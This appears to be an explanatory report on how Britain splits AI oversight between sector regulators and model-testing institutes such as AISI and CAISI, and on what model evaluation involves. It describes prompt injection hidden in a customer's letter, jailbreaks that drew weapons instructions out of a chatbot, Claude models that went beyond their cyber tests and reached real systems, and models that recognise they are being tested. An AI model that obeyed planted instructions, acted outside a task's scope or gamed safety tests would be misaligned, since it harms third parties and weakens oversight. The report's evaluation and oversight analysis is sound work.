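# Where technical evaluation capacity sits in hub-and-spoke AI supervision

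## Central bodies, sector regulators and the kinds of AI evaluation

In hub-and-spoke supervision of artificial intelligence, a government leaves AI to its existing regulators and adds a central body to support or coordinate them. The regulators are the spokes, and each holds legal powers over one industry, such as banking, telecoms or medicines. The central body is the hub, and there are two kinds. A central coordinator tries to keep the regulators' work consistent and looks for risks that none of them covers. A central testing body examines AI models itself, with its own staff and computers. One organisation can do both jobs, or a country can have a separate hub for each, as the United Kingdom does.

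The arrangement suits AI that does a single job. A medicines regulator can judge software that reads scans, because it knows how a misread scan can harm a patient. The arrangement suits general-purpose models less well. People can use these models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for many purposes across sectors, and their developers often hold no licence from the regulators of the industries that use the models. Testing one takes specialised staff, computing power and access to the model, which many sector regulators lack.

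### A bank, a model and a complaint

Suppose a British bank uses a general-purpose model to help with customer complaints. The bank pays the model's developer, an AI company, for access. When a customer writes that the bank wrongly charged an overdraft fee, the bank's software sends the model the letter, the account history and a set of instructions. The model sorts the complaint by type, drafts a reply and suggests whether to refund the fee. An employee then approves the draft, although a more automated system would skip this step. The example is invented, but *Scaling customer-facing AI*, by the consultancy PwC, lists complaints handling among the tasks for which financial firms are deploying more AI.

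A public body could examine the developer, the model, a bank's application (the model plus the instructions, records and human checks around it), or the effect on the whole market once many banks use AI in the same way.

The application has the most regulators overseeing it. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), commissioned by the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets out who does what in British finance. The FCA supervises conduct, including how firms treat their customers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks. The Information Commissioner's Office covers data protection across industries, and the Competition and Markets Authority does the same for competition. For the complaints system, the FCA would rely mainly on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers,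 and on the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named individuals answerable for parts of the business. The PRA has rules on how banks check their quantitative models, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes as a live expectation "with enforcement bite".

The developer is harder for the FCA to regulate, because the FCA's authority covers regulated financial activities and a company that merely supplies a language model to a bank does not ordinarily carry one out. The bank therefore stays accountable for outcomes that depend partly on a model whose behaviour it does not control. One way around this is for the Treasury to designate a supplier as a critical third party, which it can do if the supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England then oversee the services that the supplier provides to the sector.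 But this power covers the resilience of a service, and a reliable service can still deliver a model that behaves badly. Mills noted that the regime covers only systemic issues and suggested that the FCA ask the government for more powers.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK body with the skill to test the model, but it works by agreement with developers and has no authority over the bank. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, whose job includes spotting systemic risk, is responsible for the wider market, along with the FCA and the PRA.

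### Four questions about the same system

An official who asks whether the bank's system is safe could be asking any of the following, and each question calls for different evidence.

1. What can the model do?
2. Do its safeguards hold?
3. Does this particular application work safely?
4. Does many firms' reliance on the same model create a shared risk?

Model evaluation tests a model's abilities and safeguards apart from any one use. The bank only wants to know whether the model can follow a long, angry letter in poor English. Governments set up testing bodies to examine other abilities. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI's first public overview of its results covers cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers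 gave two reasons for the state to do such work. Developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and tests that bear on national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The second reason is strong for tests related to weapons but weak for tests on complaints about overdraft fees. For complaints, the bank's own old letters and its staff's decisions on them are better test material than any state laboratory has.

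Safeguards are the training, filters and other controls meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, and evaluators test them by trying to get past them. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. In the complaints system, a customer might hide a line in a letter that instructs the model to approve a refund or reveal someone else's account details. Whether this works depends on how well the model resists such instructions and on what the bank's software lets it see and do, so the bank still has testing to do even after a thorough test of the model.

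That part belongs to application evaluation, which means testing a product or process in the setting where people use it. Here an evaluator would check how often the system misfiles a complaint from a bereaved customer, whether it gives the right reasons for a refusal, and whether the employee who approves the drafts reads them. Firms can already test their use of AI with the FCA. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms, told the Mills Review that it wants firms to be able to explain how AI contributed to an outcome, and that it wants the FCA to set clear expectations on record keeping and on routes to a human being. According to a summary by the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow, it also said it receives very few complaints about firms' use of AI. This is mildly reassuring at best, because a customer who gets a wrong answer may not know that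 a model drafted it, and so may not mention AI in the complaint.

Shared reliance on one model can create a risk even when every application passes its own test. If the developer updates the model and the new version starts to treat one kind of valid complaint as unfounded, ten banks might each see refunds fall slightly, within the usual range. Only someone who has figures from all ten, and knows that they all use the same model, can see what has happened. Mills wrote more generally that a fault or outage at one provider can hit many firms at once, that similar models can push firms toward similar decisions, and that regulators may have limited sight of how concentrated the supply of models is. None of this, Mills wrote, is "visible firm by firm". Assessing these risks would require a record of which firms use which model and for what, which neither kind of evaluation produces.

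A good answer to one of the four questions is poor evidence about the others. Knowing whether a model could help a chemist make a poison, or how strong its safeguards are, reveals little about whether it will write good letters to a bank's customers or state the bank's refund policy correctly. Much of the imprecise discussion about whether regulators "can assess AI" comes from treating these questions as one.

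### Coordination, testing and enforcement

The bodies that might ask these questions also differ in what they can do with the answers. Suppose AISI discovers that hidden text in a document reliably makes the bank's chosen model disclose confidential material. AISI can tell the developer, which may fix the fault, but it cannot order the bank to switch the system off. The FCA can act against the bank, but it may not know about the weakness, and even if it does, it may lack the staff to reproduce the attack and judge how much it matters for complaints. A coordinator could work out that insurers, hospitals and energy suppliers use the same model and alert their regulators, but it could neither have found the fault nor made anyone fix it. None of these bodies can do the testing, enforcement and coordination alone, so they have to share their results.

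A proposal from early 2023 shows how separate coordination can be from the other two. The Confederation of British Industry, a business lobby group, wanted an "AI governance hub" inside government. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the hub would have helped regulators work together, issued central guidance and given businesses a place to raise concerns that had no obvious regulator. The group said the hub should have no statutory basis or enforcement powers, and nothing in the reported plan involved testing a model.

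British government has roughly this separation today. The science department set up the central function that coordinates regulators. AISI began in the same department but is now part of the Cabinet Office. Enforcement stays with the FCA and other regulators. The FCA coordinates with the communications regulator Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. A legislature could instead give one agency the right both to test a model and to penalise its developer.

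### How the powers and the skills came apart

The British arrangement dates from March 2023, when the UK government, in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), chose to rely on existing regulators and ruled out a new one for AI. Regulators would apply five principles within their own remits: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the means to contest a decision. At first they would have no statutory duty to do so. Central government would support them and monitor risks across the economy.

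The testing bodies were created later and for a different reason. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, traces the UK institute to worries after the release of ChatGPT that governing AI only at the point of use might not be enough. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025. The United States placed its AI Safety Institute at NIST, the standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and it is now called CAISSI.

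The European Union's AI Act establishes a hub-and-spoke structure in law. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities, often existing sector regulators, oversee most AI systems in use.

The British government argued for leaving AI to sector regulators because risk depends on use. A chatbot that summarises a long article poses different dangers from the same chatbot giving medical advice, and the people who understand medicine or banking are best placed to tell what counts as harm there. This argument is persuasive for applications but much weaker for the other three questions. In its white paper, the government acknowledged that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within the remit of any single regulator, and that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product built on it. It still judged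 specific regulation of such models premature. Its plan listed seven central functions, from monitoring the framework to watching for new technology, but did not include testing general-purpose models.

The white paper also identified possible skills gaps at many regulators, though not all: technical knowledge of AI, understanding of how a single use can fall under several sets of rules, and the capacity to work with outside specialists in testing and standards. A year later, in its response to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government conceded that some regulators had put the right expertise in place while others were "less prepared". It offered regulators £10 million to build up their skills and tools, and gave the new institute the job of leading evaluations within government.

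The UK created a coordinator to serve regulators and a separate testing body, AISI, whose mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of advanced AI. This difference in purpose affects who receives the results. When the UK government described in 2025 where AISI's findings go day to day, it named AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts, but not sector regulators. Regulators can still read what AISI publishes.

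The complaints system, or anything like it, is therefore hard to supervise properly, because sector regulators hold most of the legal powers while central bodies have most of the skill in testing general-purpose models. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, similarly found that AISI has world-class technical capacity but relies on companies' voluntary cooperation and has little connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

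One argument for the split is that a single expert team can test a model once for every sector, whereas a dozen regulators would each have to hire scarce specialists and repeat much of the same work. This saves work only if the findings arrive in a form that regulators can use. Some people agree that they often do not, but disagree about what to do about it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm. Mills would keep the existing regulators, build a closer relationship between the FCA and AISI, and give the FCA a modest capability of its own to assess models, so that it does not rely entirely on what firms and developers tell it. Ministers have left the matter open. McCann (2026) reports in *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan,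 indicated that stricter rules could follow if voluntary testing was no longer enough to protect the public.

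## What it takes to test a general-purpose model

Mills wants the Financial Conduct Authority to have a modest capability of its own to assess models, and how modest it can be depends on what the work involves. An evaluation starts with a written description of a risk and ends with a report that others can act on, and the stages in between need different people and equipment. A team that lacks something at one stage can usually still produce a score, so a shortage often leads to a wrong result that looks sound.

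### Stating the risk

"The model could help hackers" is too vague to test. A team can test a narrower claim, for instance that the model, starting from one compromised laptop, can take over a company's network without human help. This claim specifies where the attack begins, how much help the model gets and what counts as success. Writing it takes little computing power but requires people with first-hand knowledge of the harm, such as penetration testers for network attacks or fraud investigators for scams. Those who write claims about weapons also need security clearance. A team without such people tends to test whatever is easy to score, such as exam questions about security, which a model can answer well without being able to carry out an attack.

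The claim also determines the kind of experiment. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists tests of dangerous capabilities, tests of safeguards, propensity tests and human uplift studies. Propensity tests check whether a model misbehaves of its own accord, for example by deceiving its users. Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task.

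A safeguard test can check, for example, whether a model follows instructions hidden in a bank customer's letter. An uplift study takes much more work because it needs human participants and a comparison group that works without the model.

### Getting access to the model

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, which is enough to answer many questions about it. But when a model refuses a dangerous request, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability to help or its safeguards prevented it from helping. To measure the ability, the tester needs a version with fewer safeguards, and for a closed model only the developer can supply one. Answering other questions requires the developer's internal documents or the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces.

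| Access | What the tester can do | Questions it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests and read the replies | Does the released model give harmful help? Does it obey instructions hidden in a document? | Whether a refusal conceals an ability |
| Version with fewer safeguards | Send the same requests without some of the filters and refusals | What could the model do for someone who got past its safeguards? | How hard it is to get past them |
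| Internal documents | Read about training, the developer's own tests, monitoring and incidents | Does the developer's safety argument hold up? | Whatever the developer did not look for or write down |
| Model weights | Retrain the model, alter it and inspect its internal activity | Can further training bring out more ability? What happens inside the model as it answers? | How the developer's staff use and monitor the model |

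Hurel and colleagues sort access into three levels. A black-box tester sees only the model's outputs. A grey-box tester also gets partial information, such as the probabilities behind each word, and may be able to retrain the model on new data. A white-box tester gets everything, including weights, training data and development records. These levels are convenient for negotiating with a developer, but the top one combines the model's weights with the developer's documents, which a regulator may need separately. A tester with only the weights cannot judge whether the company would notice a model misbehaving on its own systems, and a tester with only the documents must trust the company's measurements.

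More access to a model lets testers draw firmer conclusions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote in a June progress report that deeper access had let it put bounds on a risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. Hurel and colleagues note that black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs, can bias the result through their choice of inputs, and may misjudge why a model responded as it did. However, there is no agreed minimum level of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promises outside evaluators "sufficient access", a phrase researchers have found ambiguous.

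Access also makes the tester a target. The RUSI paper lists seven security risks, from theft of the model to login details that still work after the testing contract has ended. One example is LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A regulator that asks for weights therefore needs secure machines and vetted staff. If it lacks them, the developer has a good reason to refuse. Google supported the RUSI project, and developers have an interest in stressing the risks of outside access. Even so, the paper argues against blanket restrictions and for protections suited to each test, such as access that expires on a set date. It considers only non-government evaluators and closed models.

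### Models that need no permission

The developer of an open-weight model has published the model's parameters, so any public body with enough computing power can download it, remove its safeguards, retrain it and examine its internal workings without negotiating access. A regulator that runs the model on its own machines can also test it on confidential case files without sending them to an AI company.

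The drawback is that the most capable models are closed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It matched open and closed models with similar scores and compared their release dates. On short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On long simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 trailed by six to ten months.

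AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. However, the comparison covers closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not claim that open models will match those jumps after the same lag.

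A sector regulator can therefore use the best open-weight model as a rough stand-in for what closed models could do in cyber security about half a year earlier. AISI warns against extending the half-year estimate to other abilities. Models with similar abilities may also behave differently, so a regulator has to test a bank's own model to learn whether it would obey an instruction hidden in a letter.

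### Building the tasks

AISI's comparison on short tasks used 70 exercises in areas such as cryptography and web security. A technical person who knows little about security could do 18 of them, while eight typically require ten or more years' experience. For longer tests, AISI has cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for the model to find. One of them, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Experts have to design such a network, plant the flaws and check that every step is possible. Few financial or medical regulators employ people who can do this, though they are much better placed to write test cases for complaints handling.

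Poor tasks can overstate or understate what a model can do. If the questions and answers are already on the internet, they may have been in the model's training data, and the score partly measures memory. AISI's ranges lack active defenders and carry no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model's success there overstates the danger to a well-defended bank. Once every new model solves every task, the test can no longer be used to compare them.

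That last problem is getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. One response is to set much longer tasks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch AI, models must recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, and current models can finish jobs that would take a person weeks. But longer tasks make testing more expensive, because measuring how long a person takes over a three-week task means paying someone for three weeks.

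### Drawing out the model's full ability

Elicitation is testers' term for getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers may rewrite the instructions, give the model tools such as a command line, allow it more attempts, train it further or let it work for longer. The length of a model's work is usually measured in tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes, and developers charge by the token.

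The token limit can greatly change a test result. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of cyber tasks a model could manage by how long a human would need for them. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. A tester using the lower limit would therefore have reported less than a third of the ability found with the higher one.

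AISI's short tasks had a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which is near the lower of those two budgets. AISI also ran a larger set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. This is good evidence that the estimated lag does not depend on the token limit, but it does not show that the scores are close to the highest the models could achieve.

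The computing is inexpensive. AISI puts the price of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten runs with Opus therefore cost about $850, which any national regulator can afford. Engineers who know how to get the best out of a new model are harder to find. A team without them will underestimate the model's capabilities, which for a body that has to warn of danger is a worse error than overestimating them.

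An application evaluation calls for the opposite approach, which is to leave the bank's instructions as written. A tester who improves them is no longer testing what the bank's customers get.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that this may weaken the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the tester learns little about how it behaves otherwise, and more computing power will not necessarily help.

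### Running trials and reading transcripts

A model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task. AISI allowed five attempts at each short task and averaged ten runs on The Last Ones. Repetition matters even more for behaviour that appears only occasionally.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model with strong cyber skills. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards and deliberately left internet access on, as it did for all such tests at the time. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. If every run carried the same chance of this, about 21%, a team that had the resources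 for only five runs would have had about a 30% chance of never seeing this behaviour.

The incident also shows why a test facility has to contain the model as well as keep thieves out. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. A regulator with a small team and ordinary office computers probably could not run this kind of test safely.

Testers have to read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did in each run, because a score does not show why the model passed or failed. A model may fail because a tool broke, or pass because it found the answer in a file that the testers forgot to remove. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, and AISI got it to attempt them by asking again. A team that overlooked the refusals would have counted them as inability. Even careful reading may leave the cause of a failure unclear. When a model stalled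 halfway through a cyber range, AISI could not tell from its progress alone whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

Testing can produce more transcripts than any staff can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cyber tests run by one of Anthropic's evaluation partners. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which Anthropic found only while gathering material to share with METR.

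Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. No human team could have read that many. The search found no further incident as serious, which is somewhat reassuring, but a Claude model looking for misconduct by Claude models may have missed things that a different reader would have noticed.

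### Estimating uncertainty and reporting

Even 43 runs of Mythos 5 give only a rough estimate. By a standard statistical calculation, nine cases in 43 are compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 35%. If all 43 runs had gone well, the testers could have ruled out only rates above roughly 7%. To be equally confident that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one run in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 runs in which it never appeared. At $85 a run, testing one model for that one behaviour would cost about $255,000.

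More runs cannot make up for too few tasks. AISI's expert category has eight tasks, so solving one more raises a model's score by 12.5 percentage points, which a team without a statistician may well report as progress.

A test report should give the model version, the date, the token limit, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards, because a change in any of these can change the result. The date matters because cyber capability is advancing quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's November 2025 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the institute had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A regulator that takes six months to act on a finding about cyber risk is relying on tests of older models.

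Confidentiality can keep the evidence a regulator most needs out of a published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR marked in the text. A regulator that sees only the conclusions cannot check whether they hold for the way its own industry uses the model.

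### What it costs to do this more than once

Regulators could save money by sharing one expert team. If a full testing programme costs C a year, n regulators that each build their own spend nC in total. If they share one, they spend C + nT, where T is what each regulator spends on specifying tests for its sector and reading the results.

For illustration, suppose C = £50 million (not AISI's actual budget), n = 10 and T = £2 million.

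- Ten separate programmes cost 10 × £50 million = £500 million a year.
- One shared programme costs £50 million + 10 × £2 million = £70 million a year.

Sharing is cheaper when C + nT is less than nC, that is, when T is below C(n − 1)/n. That limit is £45 million here and would be £25 million with only two regulators. Reading results should cost far less than producing them, so sharing is easily the cheaper option on these terms.

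This comparison is skewed in favour of sharing, though, because nobody proposes to build ten full programmes. Ten small teams, one for each regulator at £5 million a year, would cost £50 million in total, which is less than the shared programme, but they couldn't do most of what it does. The more realistic choice is between a shared programme and regulators that mostly lack the capacity to test these models.

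The formula also leaves out sector knowledge. A central team that has never handled a complaint can follow a regulator's specification exactly and still build a poor test. T covers the people at the regulator who would notice, yet the formula seems to favour cutting T to zero. The formula leaves out delay as well. Ten regulators that share one laboratory have to queue, and hospitals may have moved to a newer model by the time a medicines regulator's turn comes.

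The main argument for having several independent testers is that a central team's mistakes affect every regulator that relies on it. If the central team sets its token limit too low, all ten regulators will underestimate the model, whereas separate teams might have disagreed and so exposed the mistake.

### When specialists cannot rule out a risk

Both totals are based on the assumption that a programme of cost C produces an answer. For some risks it may not, no matter how good the staff are. The clearest example is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.

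Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that the danger from misalignment was low. It claims, among other things, that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believed or their abilities changing suddenly as they grew.

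Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR in October. They worked from the company's internal version, which contains material the public cannot see. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They became more worried about the company's monitoring after seeing examples missing from the public version, which suggested that it was weaker than outsiders would think.

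This was a fairly light review of a single document. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. The review's limited depth matters more than Anthropic's rights over it, since a team that could question staff and run its own tests might have settled some of the doubts.

METR has since been able to work that way. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced in mid-October that it had begun to give a METR team access much like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) put the team at six people. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published in November, drew on extensive internal data. The companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that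 catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible readings, and METR reported that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it. This work concerned a different risk, so it was not a second attempt at the October review, but it does suggest that access alone will not remove the doubt.

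Information from outside the company can also matter. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the company's evidence alone, but that other evidence had persuaded it to agree.

The underlying problem is that the science is young. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has made the models safer or only better at those tests. Until that changes, even a public body with excellent staff and every document may reach only the conclusion METR did in October, a best guess that the risk is low because the models are not yet very capable. That judgement has to be made again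 for each more capable model.

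## The UK and US institutes that test models

Britain and the United States have each assigned a small civilian body to test general-purpose models, AISI in London and CAISI in Washington. Both depend on agreements with AI companies, and neither can license a model, fine its developer or order a change. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI's expertise but notes that it is not a regulator. CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business.

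### Money and staff

The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million a financial year in a description written before it moved to the Cabinet Office. In December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, put it at £80 million, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The budget may have grown since the description was written, or Metreweli may have counted something that AISI left out. CAISSI gets $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes this as about an eighth of AISI's budget, but it is less than a tenth if the £80 million figure is right.

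The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. Its leaders have come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Staff below that level earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they do not plan to stay. AISI therefore has to keep recruiting, and it presumably attracts people partly through early access to models that few outside the companies have used. If developers stopped sharing those models, AISI might lose staff as well. Computing is a smaller worry, because AISI has priority access to public machines worth more than £1.5 billion.

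CAISI's description of itself doesn't give a headcount. If CAISI paid everyone AISI's top salary below senior leadership, about $195,000, its whole budget would cover about 50 people and leave nothing for computers or secure rooms.

The American centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lasted four days in the post in April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

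Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre influence and perhaps money. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped.

### The American body's three names

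The US AI Safety Institute grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the department changed the institute's priorities. SSTI, a group that follows American science policy, reported that the centre was to become industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research, and to help companies develop voluntary standards. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented this as the same core mission under a new name. Others expected a shift from safety to speeding up AI. The centre continued testing and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

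TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that at the end of September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. As a result, by mid-October CAISI had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Under its present mandate, CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. It compares American models with those of rival countries and looks for back doors in foreign ones. It also represents the United States in opposing foreign regulation of American technology that the US government considers burdensome. That last task may make European and British regulators trust its tests less, because they have to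 decide whether a body that defends American developers can also judge their models impartially. A published method would help to settle that doubt, which is another reason the end of publication matters.

### Agreements with developers

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow the government to evaluate models before and after release and to do research with the companies. The agreements also provide for tests in classified facilities. Developers often supply versions of their models with few or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

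OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios that those partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. CAISI had renegotiated its existing agreements to match Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

AISI has similar arrangements. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists a research partnership with Google DeepMind and closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under memoranda with the UK government. AISI and the American centre each announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving AISI recent core models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The reported list does not include Meta or xAI.

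Accounts differ on how much companies tell AISI about their work. AISI says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers get no information about how companies train their leading models. Both could be true if developers discuss their safety work but not their training data and methods. In that case, AISI could measure a model's behaviour well but would often have to guess at its cause.

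### From a test to a fix

The New York Times described one safeguard test in the spring of 2026. Four AISI experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually listed materials and a method. After such a test, the team tells the developer about the weakness, and the developer tries to fix it and reports back. This exchange is routine because AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

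The newspaper reported that the test had succeeded but agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons. This is sensible while the weakness remains unfixed, but a regulator whose supervised firms use the chatbot cannot tell from the article that they are affected, or whether the repair worked. AISI also keeps much of its other research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies.

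AISI is more open about what models can do. In the spring, it ran its cyber tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and published the results under the model's name. GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models AISI had tested and the second to complete one of its simulated network attacks from start to finish. AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview just six days after Anthropic announced that model. A regulator can use such results as a general warning, but it would have to arrange another test to learn whether a particular bank's defences would stop the same attack.

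### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's broadest publication so far is the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests. By then the institute had tested more than 30 models. The report compares results across successive models, so it shows how fast abilities and safeguards have changed as well as where they stood at the end. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists the main numbers.

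| Measure | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% in 2023 | About 50% in 2025 |
| Cyber tasks that take an expert up to ten years' experience | None completed | First one completed in 2025 |
| Success on hour-long software tasks | Under 5% two years before | Over 40% |
| Time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak | Minutes | Several hours |

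A universal jailbreak is a method of getting round a model's safety rules that works across many questions rather than just one. The time AISI needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, which is a real improvement, but AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested. The search time also doesn't measure how hard the next attack will be, because a method that took hours to find may take seconds to reuse. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

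In biology and chemistry, models beat researchers with doctorates on knowledge tests and helped untrained people succeed at laboratory work. The government said the report was neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk. Controlled tests leave out many factors that determine whether harm occurs, such as whether an attacker has equipment or a hospital has patched its software.

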